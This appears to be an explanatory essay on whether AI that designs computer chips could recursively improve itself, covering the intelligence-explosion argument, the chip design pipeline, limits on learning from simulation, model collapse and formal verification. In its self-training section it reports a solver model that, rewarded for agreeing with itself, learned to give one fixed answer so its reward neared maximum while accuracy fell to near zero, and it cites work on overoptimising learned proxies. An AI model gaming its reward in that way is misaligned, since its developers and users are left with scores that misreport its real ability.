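# Can AI That Designs Hardware Improve Itself? The Feedback That Recursive Improvement Needs

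## How AI could improve the hardware it runs on

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips, and AI systems now do part of the work of designing them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, AI tools arrange circuit blocks on a chip's surface, write some of the code that describes its logic, run the checking software and change the design in response to the results, while human engineers still decide what the chip should do. A better chip performs more computation for the same money and electricity. Developers can use the extra computation to train more capable AI, which might then design a better chip. This cycle counts as recursive self-improvement when each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. Researchers and companies disagree about whether chip design by AI has reached that point, whether it can, and how much of the cycle has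 to pass through factories and test benches.

### Good's argument, and the step it takes for granted

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

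In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated this argument as an induction. AI₁ is the first system more intelligent than any human, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. The central premise is that for every n above zero, if AIₙ exists, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, unless something prevents it. Enough of these steps would produce a system far more intelligent than any human.

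The premise rests on two assumptions. The first, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most promising target for objections, since returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. The second is that a system will use its capacities unless a "defeater" prevents it, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or an active effort to stop it.

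Neither Good nor Chalmers closely examines the step from designing a better machine to making one. Good wrote that the machine could *design* better machines, and concluded that better machines would exist. Chalmers's thesis is also about the capacity to design, but his sequence needs systems that somebody has made. He touches on this in a footnote, where he says that a shortage of resources might count either as an obstacle to using a capacity or as a sign that the capacity was never there, and that the choice hardly matters for his purposes. That is reasonable for a computer program, which needs only a machine to run on once it is finished. A finished chip design, however, is a file, and nobody can train a model on the chip until it has been manufactured.

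A faster-moving variant, which Chalmers quotes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows the effect of the omission in numbers. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work as the designers experience time, and the designers are AIs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes half a year. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years. But this sum counts only thinking time. If making each generation of chip adds a fixed quarter of a year, ten generations take about six and a half years instead of four, and the total grows without limit as generations are added. Faster designers might also find ways to shorten manufacturing, so the delay doesn't refute Good's argument, but the argument does need a further premise about building things. How plausible that premise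 is depends on what happens between a design and a working chip.

### One multiplier, from specification to data centre

Most of the arithmetic in an AI chip is multiplication and addition. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, a custom AI chip that entered its data centres in 2015. About a quarter of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 units, 65,536 in all, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. Suppose an AI system proposes a new multiplier circuit that makes each unit a tenth smaller. The saving on one unit is negligible, but across the grid it would free about 2.5% of the chip, which the designers could use for more multipliers or more memory. (The example is invented, though OpenAI reports gains of this kind for its Jalapeño chip.) Until someone builds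 and measures the new multiplier, it is a candidate design.

A chip begins as a specification. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design software, describes how planners set targets for performance, power, area, cost and delivery date, and how architects then divide the chip into blocks and give each an area budget. Only rough checks are possible this early. Simulations estimate how performance depends on the size of each block and the width of the connections, and reviews of earlier projects suggest which plans are too ambitious. Decisions at this stage can matter far more than any later improvement to the circuits. For example, Jouppi and colleagues note that an 8-bit integer multiplier can take a sixth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

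Next, engineers write the chip's logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what data moves between the chip's small internal memories, and through what logic, on each tick of its clock. The new multiplier is now a few lines to a few hundred lines of code. A program called a linter catches basic coding mistakes.

The next step is verification, which means showing that the code does what the specification requires. Simulators feed inputs to the design and compare its outputs with those of a reference model. An 8-bit multiplier can be tested completely because it has only 65,536 pairs of inputs. A 16-bit multiplier has about 4.3 billion pairs, which is still feasible, but a 32-bit one has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take more than five centuries to test at a billion pairs a second. Formal tools avoid this problem by proving mathematically that a property holds for every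 input, although Wong and colleagues note that these tools run out of capacity on wide arithmetic circuits. Teams cannot test every case for a whole chip, so they generate millions of random but legal inputs, measure how much of the code and how many of the intended situations the tests have exercised, and stop when they are satisfied with the figures. A single full run of the tests can take thousands of processor-hours. Verification takes about half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which surveyed 604 participants. Siemens EDA sells verification tools. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of total effort on some designs.

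Engineers can also load the design onto FPGAs, chips whose logic they can rewire after manufacture. Large arrays of FPGAs run the future chip's logic at around 50 million clock cycles a second, roughly a thousand times faster than a software simulation, so programmers can start an operating system on them months before the real chip arrives. Engineers can then check that the multiplier multiplies correctly inside a working system, but they can't measure how small, fast or power-efficient it will be in its own silicon, because the design is running on the FPGA's gates and wires.

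A circuit's exact size is known only in physical design. A synthesis program translates the RTL into logic gates from a catalogue that the factory supplies, and a further proof checks that the gates compute the same function as the code. Other programs place the gates on the chip and route the wires between them. A promising multiplier can lose its advantage here if its wiring is too dense, because the layout tool has to spread the gates apart, which uses up some of the saved area. Signals must also get through its slowest path within one clock cycle, about 1.4 nanoseconds at the 700 MHz of Google's first TPU. A circuit that saves area by sending signals through more gates in succession may miss that limit.

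The timing figure is a proxy score, a quick estimate used in place of measurement, and its quality depends on the process design kit, the factory's package of layout rules and device models. Design tools use the kit to calculate how quickly each kind of gate switches, how much power it leaks, and how both change with voltage, temperature and small manufacturing variations. The earliest versions of a kit, numbered 0.1 and 0.3, come entirely from physics simulation and have wide margins of uncertainty. Version 0.5 adds measurements from test wafers, version 0.9 has full measured data, and designers use version 1.0 for production. For Intel's 18A process, 22 months passed between customers having version 0.3 and the kit reaching version 1.0. So when an AI system "only simulates" its multiplier with a mature kit, it relies on many measurements that other people made earlier on other circuits.

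Before the design goes to the factory, signoff tools check it against thousands of manufacturing rules, confirm that the layout matches the intended circuit, and recompute timing and power under the worst expected conditions. The team then sends the file to the factory, a step called tapeout. Mistakes become expensive at this point because one set of the masks that print an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tapeout to the first chips in one passage and 3 to 4 months for fabrication in another. A customer who pays for priority can save several weeks.

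Bring-up is the first powering, testing and debugging of the manufactured chip. Test machines apply thousands of prepared input patterns, and engineers attach instruments to individual pins. Engineers then learn for the first time whether the small multiplier gives right answers at full clock speed and how much power it draws. Firmware can hide some faults, but others need a new version of the chip, which adds months. The new version may change only a few wiring layers or may repeat most of the route from RTL onward. New versions are normal. Among respondents who work on custom chips, Siemens EDA found that only 5% reported success with the first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. Respondents blamed firmware, power, clocking and security as well as logic errors, so the figure measures how rarely a whole chip is right the first time and is weak evidence of how often the predictions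 for a single circuit fail.

Deployment can be quick once the silicon works. Google's first TPU was running applications in its data centres within 22 days of the first tested silicon, and Jouppi and colleagues report that the whole project took 15 months from design to deployment. If the factory took its usual two or three months, about eleven months were left for everything before tapeout. However, the project had high priority and the chip was fairly simple, with at least one feature left out to save time. Wong and colleagues say the usual route takes several years. Measurements from finished chips then go into the factory's next design kit and into plans for the next chip. They are feedback in the full sense because they return to the designer and can change what it does next.

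### Three loops

Designing a smaller multiplier is one of several ways AI might speed up its own development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sorts them into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design that improve each chip, and better chips produce better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories, and the larger supply of chips produces AI that can build still more.

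The multiplier belongs to the chip technology loop. Forethought estimates that it takes about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring new chip technology into factories and print a stock of chips, and years to build new factories. The multiplier avoids the last delay, since an existing factory can often start on a new design at once. But the chip that includes it still has to be finished, then produced in sufficient numbers, then used for a training run. These delays and the design work add up to the loop's generation time, which is the time from one improved AI to the further improved AI it leads to. Forethought thinks each loop has at least an even chance of accelerating on its own, but expects AI to take over chip research later than software research, partly because hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world and automatic feedback on them is harder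 to get.

### What "the AI improved" can mean

Suppose the chip works, including its small multiplier. If its maker then announces that the company's AI has become better at chip design, the claim is ambiguous.

When AI improves hardware, the result may be only a better design. A search program that tries ten million arrangements of gates and keeps the smallest has produced something valuable, but the program itself may be unchanged. In that case, it would start from scratch if it next had to design an adder.

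A stronger claim is that the system now holds more knowledge of what works. Suppose the multiplier runs 5% slower in bring-up than predicted, and engineers trace the loss to crowded wires. If the system retains that finding, whether in a neural network's weights, a database or the next design kit, it will start with a better estimate of speed for every later circuit with crowded wires.

Alternatively, the system may have become better at finding out what slows its chips. For example, it might now add small test circuits to each chip that measure delay in the wires separately from delay in the gates, so that one round of fabrication provides the information that used to take three. This is a change in the improver, the part of the system, human or machine, that revises how the system designs and learns.

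Having the AI design an adder before and after the multiplier project, as a new task, can show whether the AI itself has improved. If its first attempt is better after the project, it has kept some knowledge. If it needs fewer measurements to turn a poor adder into a good one, it has become better at improving designs. If neither has changed, the project produced a good multiplier but didn't improve the AI.

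Hardware complicates this because a better design can help AI indirectly, even if the system that made it retained nothing. The freed 2.5% of the chip adds some computing power, and a model trained with that extra power may be a better designer. But that gain comes only after fabrication and training, and it is proportional to what the multiplier contributes to the whole. Good's argument needs the improvement to reach the designer somehow, because accumulating better designs does not by itself make the next one easier to find.

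On one view, an AI's designs add no lasting knowledge unless someone builds, measures and corrects them, however many the AI produces. On a second view, simulation and known physics can replace most of that testing. On a third, the cycle of AI improving its own hardware has already begun, with AI-assisted chips as the evidence. These views differ on four questions: how well anyone can judge a design before building it, whether lessons carry over to the next design, how strong and how fast the cycle is, and what it would take to automate the building and measuring.

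## The case that untested designs add no lasting knowledge

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, that people who expect an intelligence explosion confuse intelligence with work. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that clever enough thinking can solve a problem, and objected that "thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." He wrote that nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading the existing literature, because the experiments that would settle the question haven't been done yet. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

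Kelly conceded a good deal. He thought AI smarter than people was probably possible, expected it to speed up science, and allowed that simulations could run many times faster than the things they simulate. But somebody still has to check a simulated cell against real cells, which metabolise at their own pace. His complaint is therefore mostly about speed. The claim that untested designs add no lasting knowledge is stronger, and it needs more steps:

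1. A candidate design is a guess about how a physical thing will behave.
2. Processing the data a designer already has cannot add information about the world that those data lack.
3. A designer who picks candidates by proxy score inherits the score's errors, and generating more candidates does not reduce them.
4. Those errors shrink only when somebody builds a design, measures it and returns the result to the designer.
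5. A correction counts as lasting knowledge only if the designer keeps it in a form that changes later designs.

If all five premises hold, a system that only generates and scores designs will accumulate data without gaining any knowledge of hardware. The fourth premise is probably the weakest, because calculation can expose mistakes too.

### Designs as guesses

Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that knowledge grows when people make bold guesses and then try hard to refute them. No number of successes can prove a general theory, but a single clear failure can show that it is false. On this account, the layout of a new multiplier is a guess that a certain arrangement of gates will give right answers at full clock speed, and bring-up is a serious attempt to refute it. The same procedure costs less in software. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu,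 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a placebo-controlled experiment in which small code-writing models repaired their own programs. The models benefited from the counterexample that a failed test gave them, rather than from a second look at the problem.

Popper supports only part of the argument. He held that even the best-tested theory remains a conjecture, so he would not have reserved the word "knowledge" for designs that had passed a test. He also thought logical criticism could eliminate errors. An engineer who proves that the multiplier's code gives a wrong product for some input has refuted the design without building anything.

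The psychologist Donald Campbell extended this picture from science to learning in general. In a 1960 paper on "blind variation and selective retention", he listed three requirements for any process of discovery: a source of variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to preserve the selected ones. An AI design program seems to meet all three, since it generates candidates, ranks them by proxy score and saves the winner. The difficulty is that the score stands in for a physical trial. Campbell thought such substitutes were common in nature. An animal can see a cliff edge without falling off it, but its sight is trustworthy only because generations of earlier trials shaped it. A circuit simulator similarly relies on earlier measurements, which support its predictions less the further a design moves from the conditions they covered.

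Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, described a case in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) where measurement clearly produced knowledge that outlived the objects measured. Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested families of model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford. The theory of the time could not predict a propeller's performance accurately enough for aircraft designers to rely on, so Durand and Lesley varied the features that define a propeller's shape, such as blade width and pitch (roughly, how far the propeller would advance in one turn through a solid). Over a range of operating conditions, they measured each model's thrust and the torque needed to turn it. They expressed the results in ratios that do not depend on size, so that designers could apply them to full-size propellers.

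With the resulting charts, a designer could choose an untested propeller by interpolating between the ones Durand and Lesley had measured, even though the charts did not explain why one shape performed better than another. A collection of drawings ten times as large, with no tests, would not have made this possible. The propeller tests are good evidence that measurement can create lasting knowledge where theory is weak, and that this knowledge can cover a whole family of designs. They are weaker evidence about fields with good theory. Vincenti, who adopted Campbell's scheme, observed that as engineers learn more, they conduct many of their trials on models and on paper instead of in actual use.

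### Better minds and faster experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, splits his argument into two questions, how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion and whether experiments have to run at their usual pace.

The reply on data is that people have sometimes had everything they needed for an invention and failed to put it together. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first one did not fly until 1783. Craftsmen made lenses for many centuries before anyone built a microscope that could show cells. People can also draw conclusions from very little data. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. A better mind could perhaps learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one learns from a thousand.

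The balloon example is a fair objection to Kelly, since thought alone could have produced the design much earlier, although its inventor would still have had to fly it to be sure. The Napoleon example is less convincing. The participants needed only 168 bits to recognize Napoleon because they had seen his portrait before, so the picture only had to distinguish him from other faces they knew. Someone who had never seen him could not have learned his face from it. Like the participants, a chip designer with a mature process design kit may need very little new information, in this case very few new measurements. A designer working with an unfamiliar material is closer to someone who has never seen the face.

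*Think Twice* proposes four ways to speed up experimental work: run experiments faster, make them more efficient, run many in parallel, and choose better which ones to run. It describes a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. It also acknowledges that physical experiments will still be needed to verify models, after which a superintelligence could run the verified parts at the speed of its computers. Kelly's main point therefore still holds, but most of his confidence about the pace is no longer justified.

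Kelly's biological examples don't fit chips well. Experiments on cells can go only as fast as the cells do, but a finished chip runs hundreds of millions of clock cycles per second, so the delay comes from manufacturing it. One wafer can carry many different test circuits, which makes it practical to run experiments in parallel. But the results can't improve the other designs on that wafer, because those have already been made. An AI that needs five rounds of correction, each dependent on the last, has to wait for the factory five times, however many circuits it tests in each round.

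### What calculation can extract from existing data

Information theory makes the premise about processing data precise. Let W be some fact about the world that a designer would like to know, such as how much crowded wiring slows signals in a new factory process. Let D be the designer's data, and let Z be anything the designer computes from D. The mutual information I(W;D) is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing D reduces uncertainty about W. If W can affect Z only by way of D, then

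I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;D).

By the data processing inequality, no computation, however long, can add information about the physical world beyond what its inputs contain. Random numbers don't help, because the ones a search program uses to vary its designs are unrelated to how the wiring behaves. A trillion simulated layouts therefore contain no more information about crowded wires than the simulator and its input files did.

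The inequality limits how much information the data hold, not how much of it anyone has noticed. Tycho Brahe's records of Mars fitted an elliptical orbit before Johannes Kepler spent years on the calculations that revealed it, and astronomers knew more afterwards. So calculation alone can produce knowledge in the ordinary sense of the word. The premise rules out only the discovery of facts that the data don't settle. Logic settles whether the multiplier's circuit multiplies correctly, but the data leave much uncertain about its speed in a process that has only a version 0.1 design kit, which is not based on measurements.

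*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI models that learn from themselves. Let Q be the probabilities that a model gives to different outputs, and R those of a successor that trains only on outputs drawn from Q. The successor's expected loss, which training tries to minimise, is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's outputs, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q, and is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of its predecessor, which makes pure self-imitation "an identity operation" with no built-in direction of improvement.

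When training includes outside data, the next model is a weighted average of the previous model and the correction from those data. Suppose the data are accurate and get a weight of 5% in every round. The original error then shrinks by 5% each round, and half of it is gone after 14 rounds. If the weight instead starts at 5% and halves after every round, about 90% of the original error remains permanently, even though the weight never reaches zero. The weight in a single round therefore doesn't show whether outside data will keep correcting the model.

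### The best of a million candidates

A design program does more than imitate itself, because it picks winners. Picking winners can work even when the scores are poor. Suppose that the true merit of candidate designs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the proxy score equals true merit plus an independent, normally distributed error, also with variance 1. The expected merit of a candidate is then

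score × (variance of merit) ÷ (variance of merit + variance of error),

which here is half its score. The table gives averages for the candidate with the best score.

| Candidates | Error variance | Best score | True merit of that design | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Generating more candidates does find better designs, which counts against any claim that untested candidates are worthless. But it doesn't make the scorer more accurate, and the scorer's overestimate of the winner is 50% larger with a million candidates than with 1,000. Further gains also soon require far more candidates. To double the merit of the best of 1,000, the program would need more than ten billion.

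The last row of the table assumes a better scorer, whose error variance has fallen to 0.25 because measurements of earlier chips exposed some of its mistakes. The best of 1,000 candidates is now worth about 2.9, and the old scorer would need nearly 30,000 candidates to match that. The old scorer still does better with a million candidates, so if generation costs almost nothing, a company with a single project may do well to generate more and measure less. But the better scorer can be used again on the next project, and it also improves large searches, finding a design worth about 4.35 among a million candidates.

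Measurement can also help within one project. If engineers build the ten top-scoring designs out of 1,000, measure them accurately and keep the best, that design will be worth about 3.0, even though the scorer's error variance is still 1. The engineers might also learn from the ten results where the scorer goes wrong, if its mistakes have a common cause. If each error is specific to one design, they will have found a good chip but learned little about the next one.

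All these figures depend on errors being normally distributed, in which case very large ones almost never occur. But a simulator that is accurate for most designs may be very wrong about a few unusual ones, and a search through millions of layouts is well suited to finding them. Automatically evolved circuits are a well-known example of search exploiting such quirks.

Suppose the errors still have variance 1 but follow a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates now has a merit of only about 0.65, and the best-scoring of a million about 0.06. Generating more candidates makes the chosen design worse, until it is hardly better than one picked at random, because the highest scores come almost entirely from enormous errors. Building the chosen design would expose the error at once, whereas the same simulator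 would give it the same score again. If merit has the heavier tail instead, because a few designs are spectacularly good, generating more candidates improves the chosen design, since the top scores then mostly reflect merit.

Learned scorers sometimes behave in the more worrying way. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, whose work Chen and colleagues cite, found that true quality peaks and then falls when a system optimises a learned proxy hard enough. Heavy-tailed error is one possible cause of this pattern, but normal error of the kind in the table cannot produce it.

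### Models trained on their own outputs

The closest thing to a direct test of the argument is a self-training loop, which researchers can run with and without outside checks. "Model collapse" is the decline in performance when successive models train on more and more AI-generated data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it typically appears within a few generations if each round includes too little fresh real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every model trains entirely on the previous model's output. The damage is then severe, with rare kinds of example disappearing and the model's behaviour narrowing. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that synthetic data can halt progress even when it makes up only 0.1% of the training set. It also reports the objection that many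 catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training set-ups.

The absence of any filter is one such unrealistic feature. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new digits, a second model (the verifier) kept the most realistic 10%, and the generator retrained on those. Its images improved quickly and then levelled off. The best version scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Image quality fell badly when the generator retrained without the filter.

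The generator was receiving information about real digits, even though it seemed to improve using only its own output. The strong verifier had trained on 60,000 real images, and each decision to accept or reject an output passed some of that information to the generator. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving sooner or got worse.

Yi and colleagues also studied a simplified statistical model in which a verifier has an estimate of the right answer and accepts only outputs consistent with it. They proved that the generator improves at first, because filtering removes much of its random error, but in the long run converges on the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. By analogy, an AI that learns chip design only from a simulator would end up matching the simulator's predictions, including the wrong ones.

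Even a modest check can make the difference between learning and collapse. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), one language model served as both proposer, writing short Python programs with inputs, and solver, predicting what each program would print. In some runs, a gate admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its own 16 answers. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% in all four set-ups, including those that rewarded the solver for matching the program's actual output.

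The solvers collapsed for different reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, and within about 200 training steps its reward was near the maximum while its accuracy was near zero. A solver rewarded for true answers failed because the pool filled with programs with ambiguous output, such as output that changed from run to run. When Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language that cannot produce ambiguous output, solvers rewarded for true answers stayed close to their starting level without the gate, while those rewarded for agreement still collapsed.

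These results weaken the premise that only building and measuring can correct a designer's errors. The solver's accuracy rose nearly fivefold when its reward was agreement, although the gate never indicated which answers were right. Much of the ability was presumably in the model already. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives a theory of how this could work, in which self-training "sharpens" a model so that it more reliably produces the answers to which it already assigns the highest probability. The method is limited by how much probability the original model gave to good answers, although deliberate exploration can relax that limit. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) attribute such gains to a gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check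 solutions, and use the gap to estimate how far self-improvement can go. A chip-design AI could likewise improve for some time by drawing out what its training data already contained.

Accurate feedback does not guarantee progress either. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that the performance of models trained on programming problems rose and then collapsed, even though an automatic grader did check their code. The experiments covered only one family of models and one training algorithm, so the result may not generalise.

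A system may also fail to retain the lessons from its feedback. *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving* (2026) uses the term "scientific amnesia" for a company's training process that rediscovers the same settings, or repeats the same mistakes, each time it updates a model. The model may keep its earlier abilities while the process that improves it learns nothing. In the multiplier example, this would mean measuring each chip without the improver changing as a result.

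A weaker form of the argument therefore holds. An AI that never tests its designs can find better ones and learn what its existing data imply, but it needs some outside check to correct errors that it shares with its scorer. A proof done in software can provide that check for logic, but speed and power in a new manufacturing process eventually have to be measured on fabricated chips. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside signal degrade, that practical systems don't need to run such loops, and that nobody has yet established how little outside signal is enough.

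## The case that simulation and known physics can replace most tests

Defenders of simulation can accept that a designer needs some outside check, but they argue that a small one is enough and that chip designers already have most of it. They start with examples in which calculation alone produced knowledge that nobody had put in.

### Knowledge from rules alone

In 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games to learn from. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. At each turn, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program looked further ahead to find better moves. The network then trained on the search's choices and the results of the games, which made the next search stronger. Within about four hours, AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish, one of the strongest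 chess programs of the time. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6.

This kind of self-play doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best. AlphaZero needed only computation to find them. It also had a perfect simulator, since a checkmate in a computer's memory is a real checkmate. Digital logic can be simulated perfectly too, so an AI could practise on millions of multiplier circuits, discard the incorrect ones and become better at designing small correct ones without a factory, though it would learn less about how fast the circuits run or how much power they use.

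### What formal verification proves

Discarding the incorrect circuits requires a check that covers every input, which ordinary testing can't provide for a large multiplier. Paulson (2023), in *Mike Gordon and hardware verification*, recalls how Gordon, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found a way to model circuits in formal logic that worked the same for single transistors as for components containing thousands of them. Gordon represented each component as a statement about the values on its wires. For example, suppose an engineer builds an AND gate from a NAND gate followed by an inverter, with inputs a and b, output c and an internal wire m. The circuit is then the statement

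there is some m such that m = ¬(a ∧ b) and c = ¬m.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives c = a ∧ b, the specification of an AND gate. The proof holds for all inputs, and the engineer can now use the AND gate as a single component in a larger proof. However, if the engineer mistakenly describes a circuit that connects power directly to ground, the description contradicts itself. A contradiction implies every specification, so the proof succeeds even though the circuit would burn out.

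Intel has applied formal verification to most of its processors for decades, using a technique called symbolic simulation. Engineers feed named variables into a simulated circuit instead of 0s and 1s, and each gate outputs an expression in those variables, so a single run covers every combination of values. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the most ambitious early use. The team spent about twenty person-years on proofs for the part of the Core i7 that does its arithmetic, which carries out more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction, and dropped the usual large campaign of random tests for it.

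Three bugs still reached silicon, the fewest of any major block of the processor, and simulations of the whole chip caught two others that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues traced three of the five to incorrect specifications and two to proofs that the team had not finished in time, so none had slipped past a completed proof against a correct specification. This is good evidence that calculation can replace most testing of logic, although these engineers had years of experience with similar processors.

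Errors in specifications point to a limit that better proof software can't remove. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn argues that a proof relates one model to another and can't cover the physical chip, which people can only observe and measure, or the designer's intention. The paper discusses Viper, a British microprocessor for safety-critical uses, parts of which she verified in the late 1980s. She found errors in two of Viper's specifications that were not evident in the manufactured chips. She had also swapped the names of two wires in her own formal description of a circuit diagram, and noticed only by chance after deriving plausible results from the faulty version. Even the most detailed model in her project left out transistors, electrical effects and timing.

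A specification can also be correct and still omit something important. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in 2018, let a program deduce secret data from side effects such as timing, even though the processor met its functional specification. These attacks on real processors prompted Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, to check a new property on an Intel processor, that the result of each operation depends only on that operation's own inputs. Symbolic simulation gives every value a name, so an unexpected name in a result reveals a leak. They found several previously unknown leaks in places where the specification left a result undefined and the circuit output data from an earlier operation.

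### Designing what nobody can build yet

Proofs about logic don't show that a physical device will work. For that, defenders of simulation can turn to a method proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Part I* recounts that he named it "exploratory engineering". He describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*. The aim is to show that a device is possible, even if nobody yet has the tools to make it. Drexler used the related term "design-ahead" for designing such devices in advance, so that people can exploit the tools quickly once they arrive.

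His model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published an analysis of space travel by rocket in 1903. If a rocket has mass m₀ at launch and m₁ once its fuel has gone, and its exhaust leaves at speed v, the rocket gains a speed of

Δv = v × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁).

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must be about 8.5 times as heavy at launch as when its fuel runs out. If the exhaust were 20% slower, the ratio would rise to about 14. That is hard for a rocket that keeps its empty tanks but feasible for one that drops them on the way. The conclusion that rockets can reach orbit therefore holds even with a large error in the exhaust speed, and the first satellite confirmed it in 1957.

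Knowing that a rocket can work is much easier than building one that does. According to a 1993 review by Joseph Oefelein and Vigor Yang, engineers needed about 2,000 full-scale tests to cure violent oscillations in the burning fuel of the F-1, the main engine of the Saturn V Moon rocket. Drexler's proposals have a weaker record than Tsiolkovsky's. Nobody has built the molecular factories he analysed in *Nanosystems* (1992), and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that atoms would be too crowded and too sticky for machines to place them as Drexler imagined. Such disputes are hard to settle by calculation when the two sides disagree about which effects to include.

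Safety margins can make a design robust, but chips have limited room for them. Suppose a signal must cross a circuit within 1.4 nanoseconds, and the simulator's timing errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 nanoseconds. If the predicted time is 1.0 nanoseconds, the chance of missing the limit is about 1 in 30,000. If the designer saves area by letting the predicted time rise to 1.3 nanoseconds, the chance is about 16%. An AI that makes each multiplier a tenth smaller can easily lose that gain by leaving a wide margin.

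A larger improvement can still be worthwhile after a safety margin reduces it. Google's first TPU ran its intended workloads about 15 to 30 times faster than the ordinary processors and graphics chips of its day. If its designers had set the clock 20% slower to be safe, it would still have been at least 12 times faster. Design-ahead is therefore better suited to new architectures that could bring large gains than to the small refinements that make up much of chip design. Chip companies already do this to a modest extent when they start designs with an early process design kit, long before the factory's process is ready.

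### How few observations a strong reasoner needs

Exploratory engineering takes the laws of physics as given. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story and essay *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the bolder claim that a superintelligence could infer such laws from very little data. In the story, people on a much smarter Earth see stars change brightness, one per second, and realise that the changes encode a picture of about 4.2 million bits. Further pictures follow at ten-year intervals. After three pictures, equivalent to only three frames of video, physicists have a good theory of the five-dimensional world in the pictures. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

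Yudkowsky's argument relies on how far human reasoning falls short of the theoretical limit. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so choosing one of 2ᵏ equally likely hypotheses takes at least k bits. A thousand bits could in principle single out one hypothesis from about 10³⁰¹, and an uncompressed picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits. He described a perfectly efficient reasoner using Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. This procedure would need infinite computing power, so it shows what could be inferred from the data in principle, not what any machine could do.

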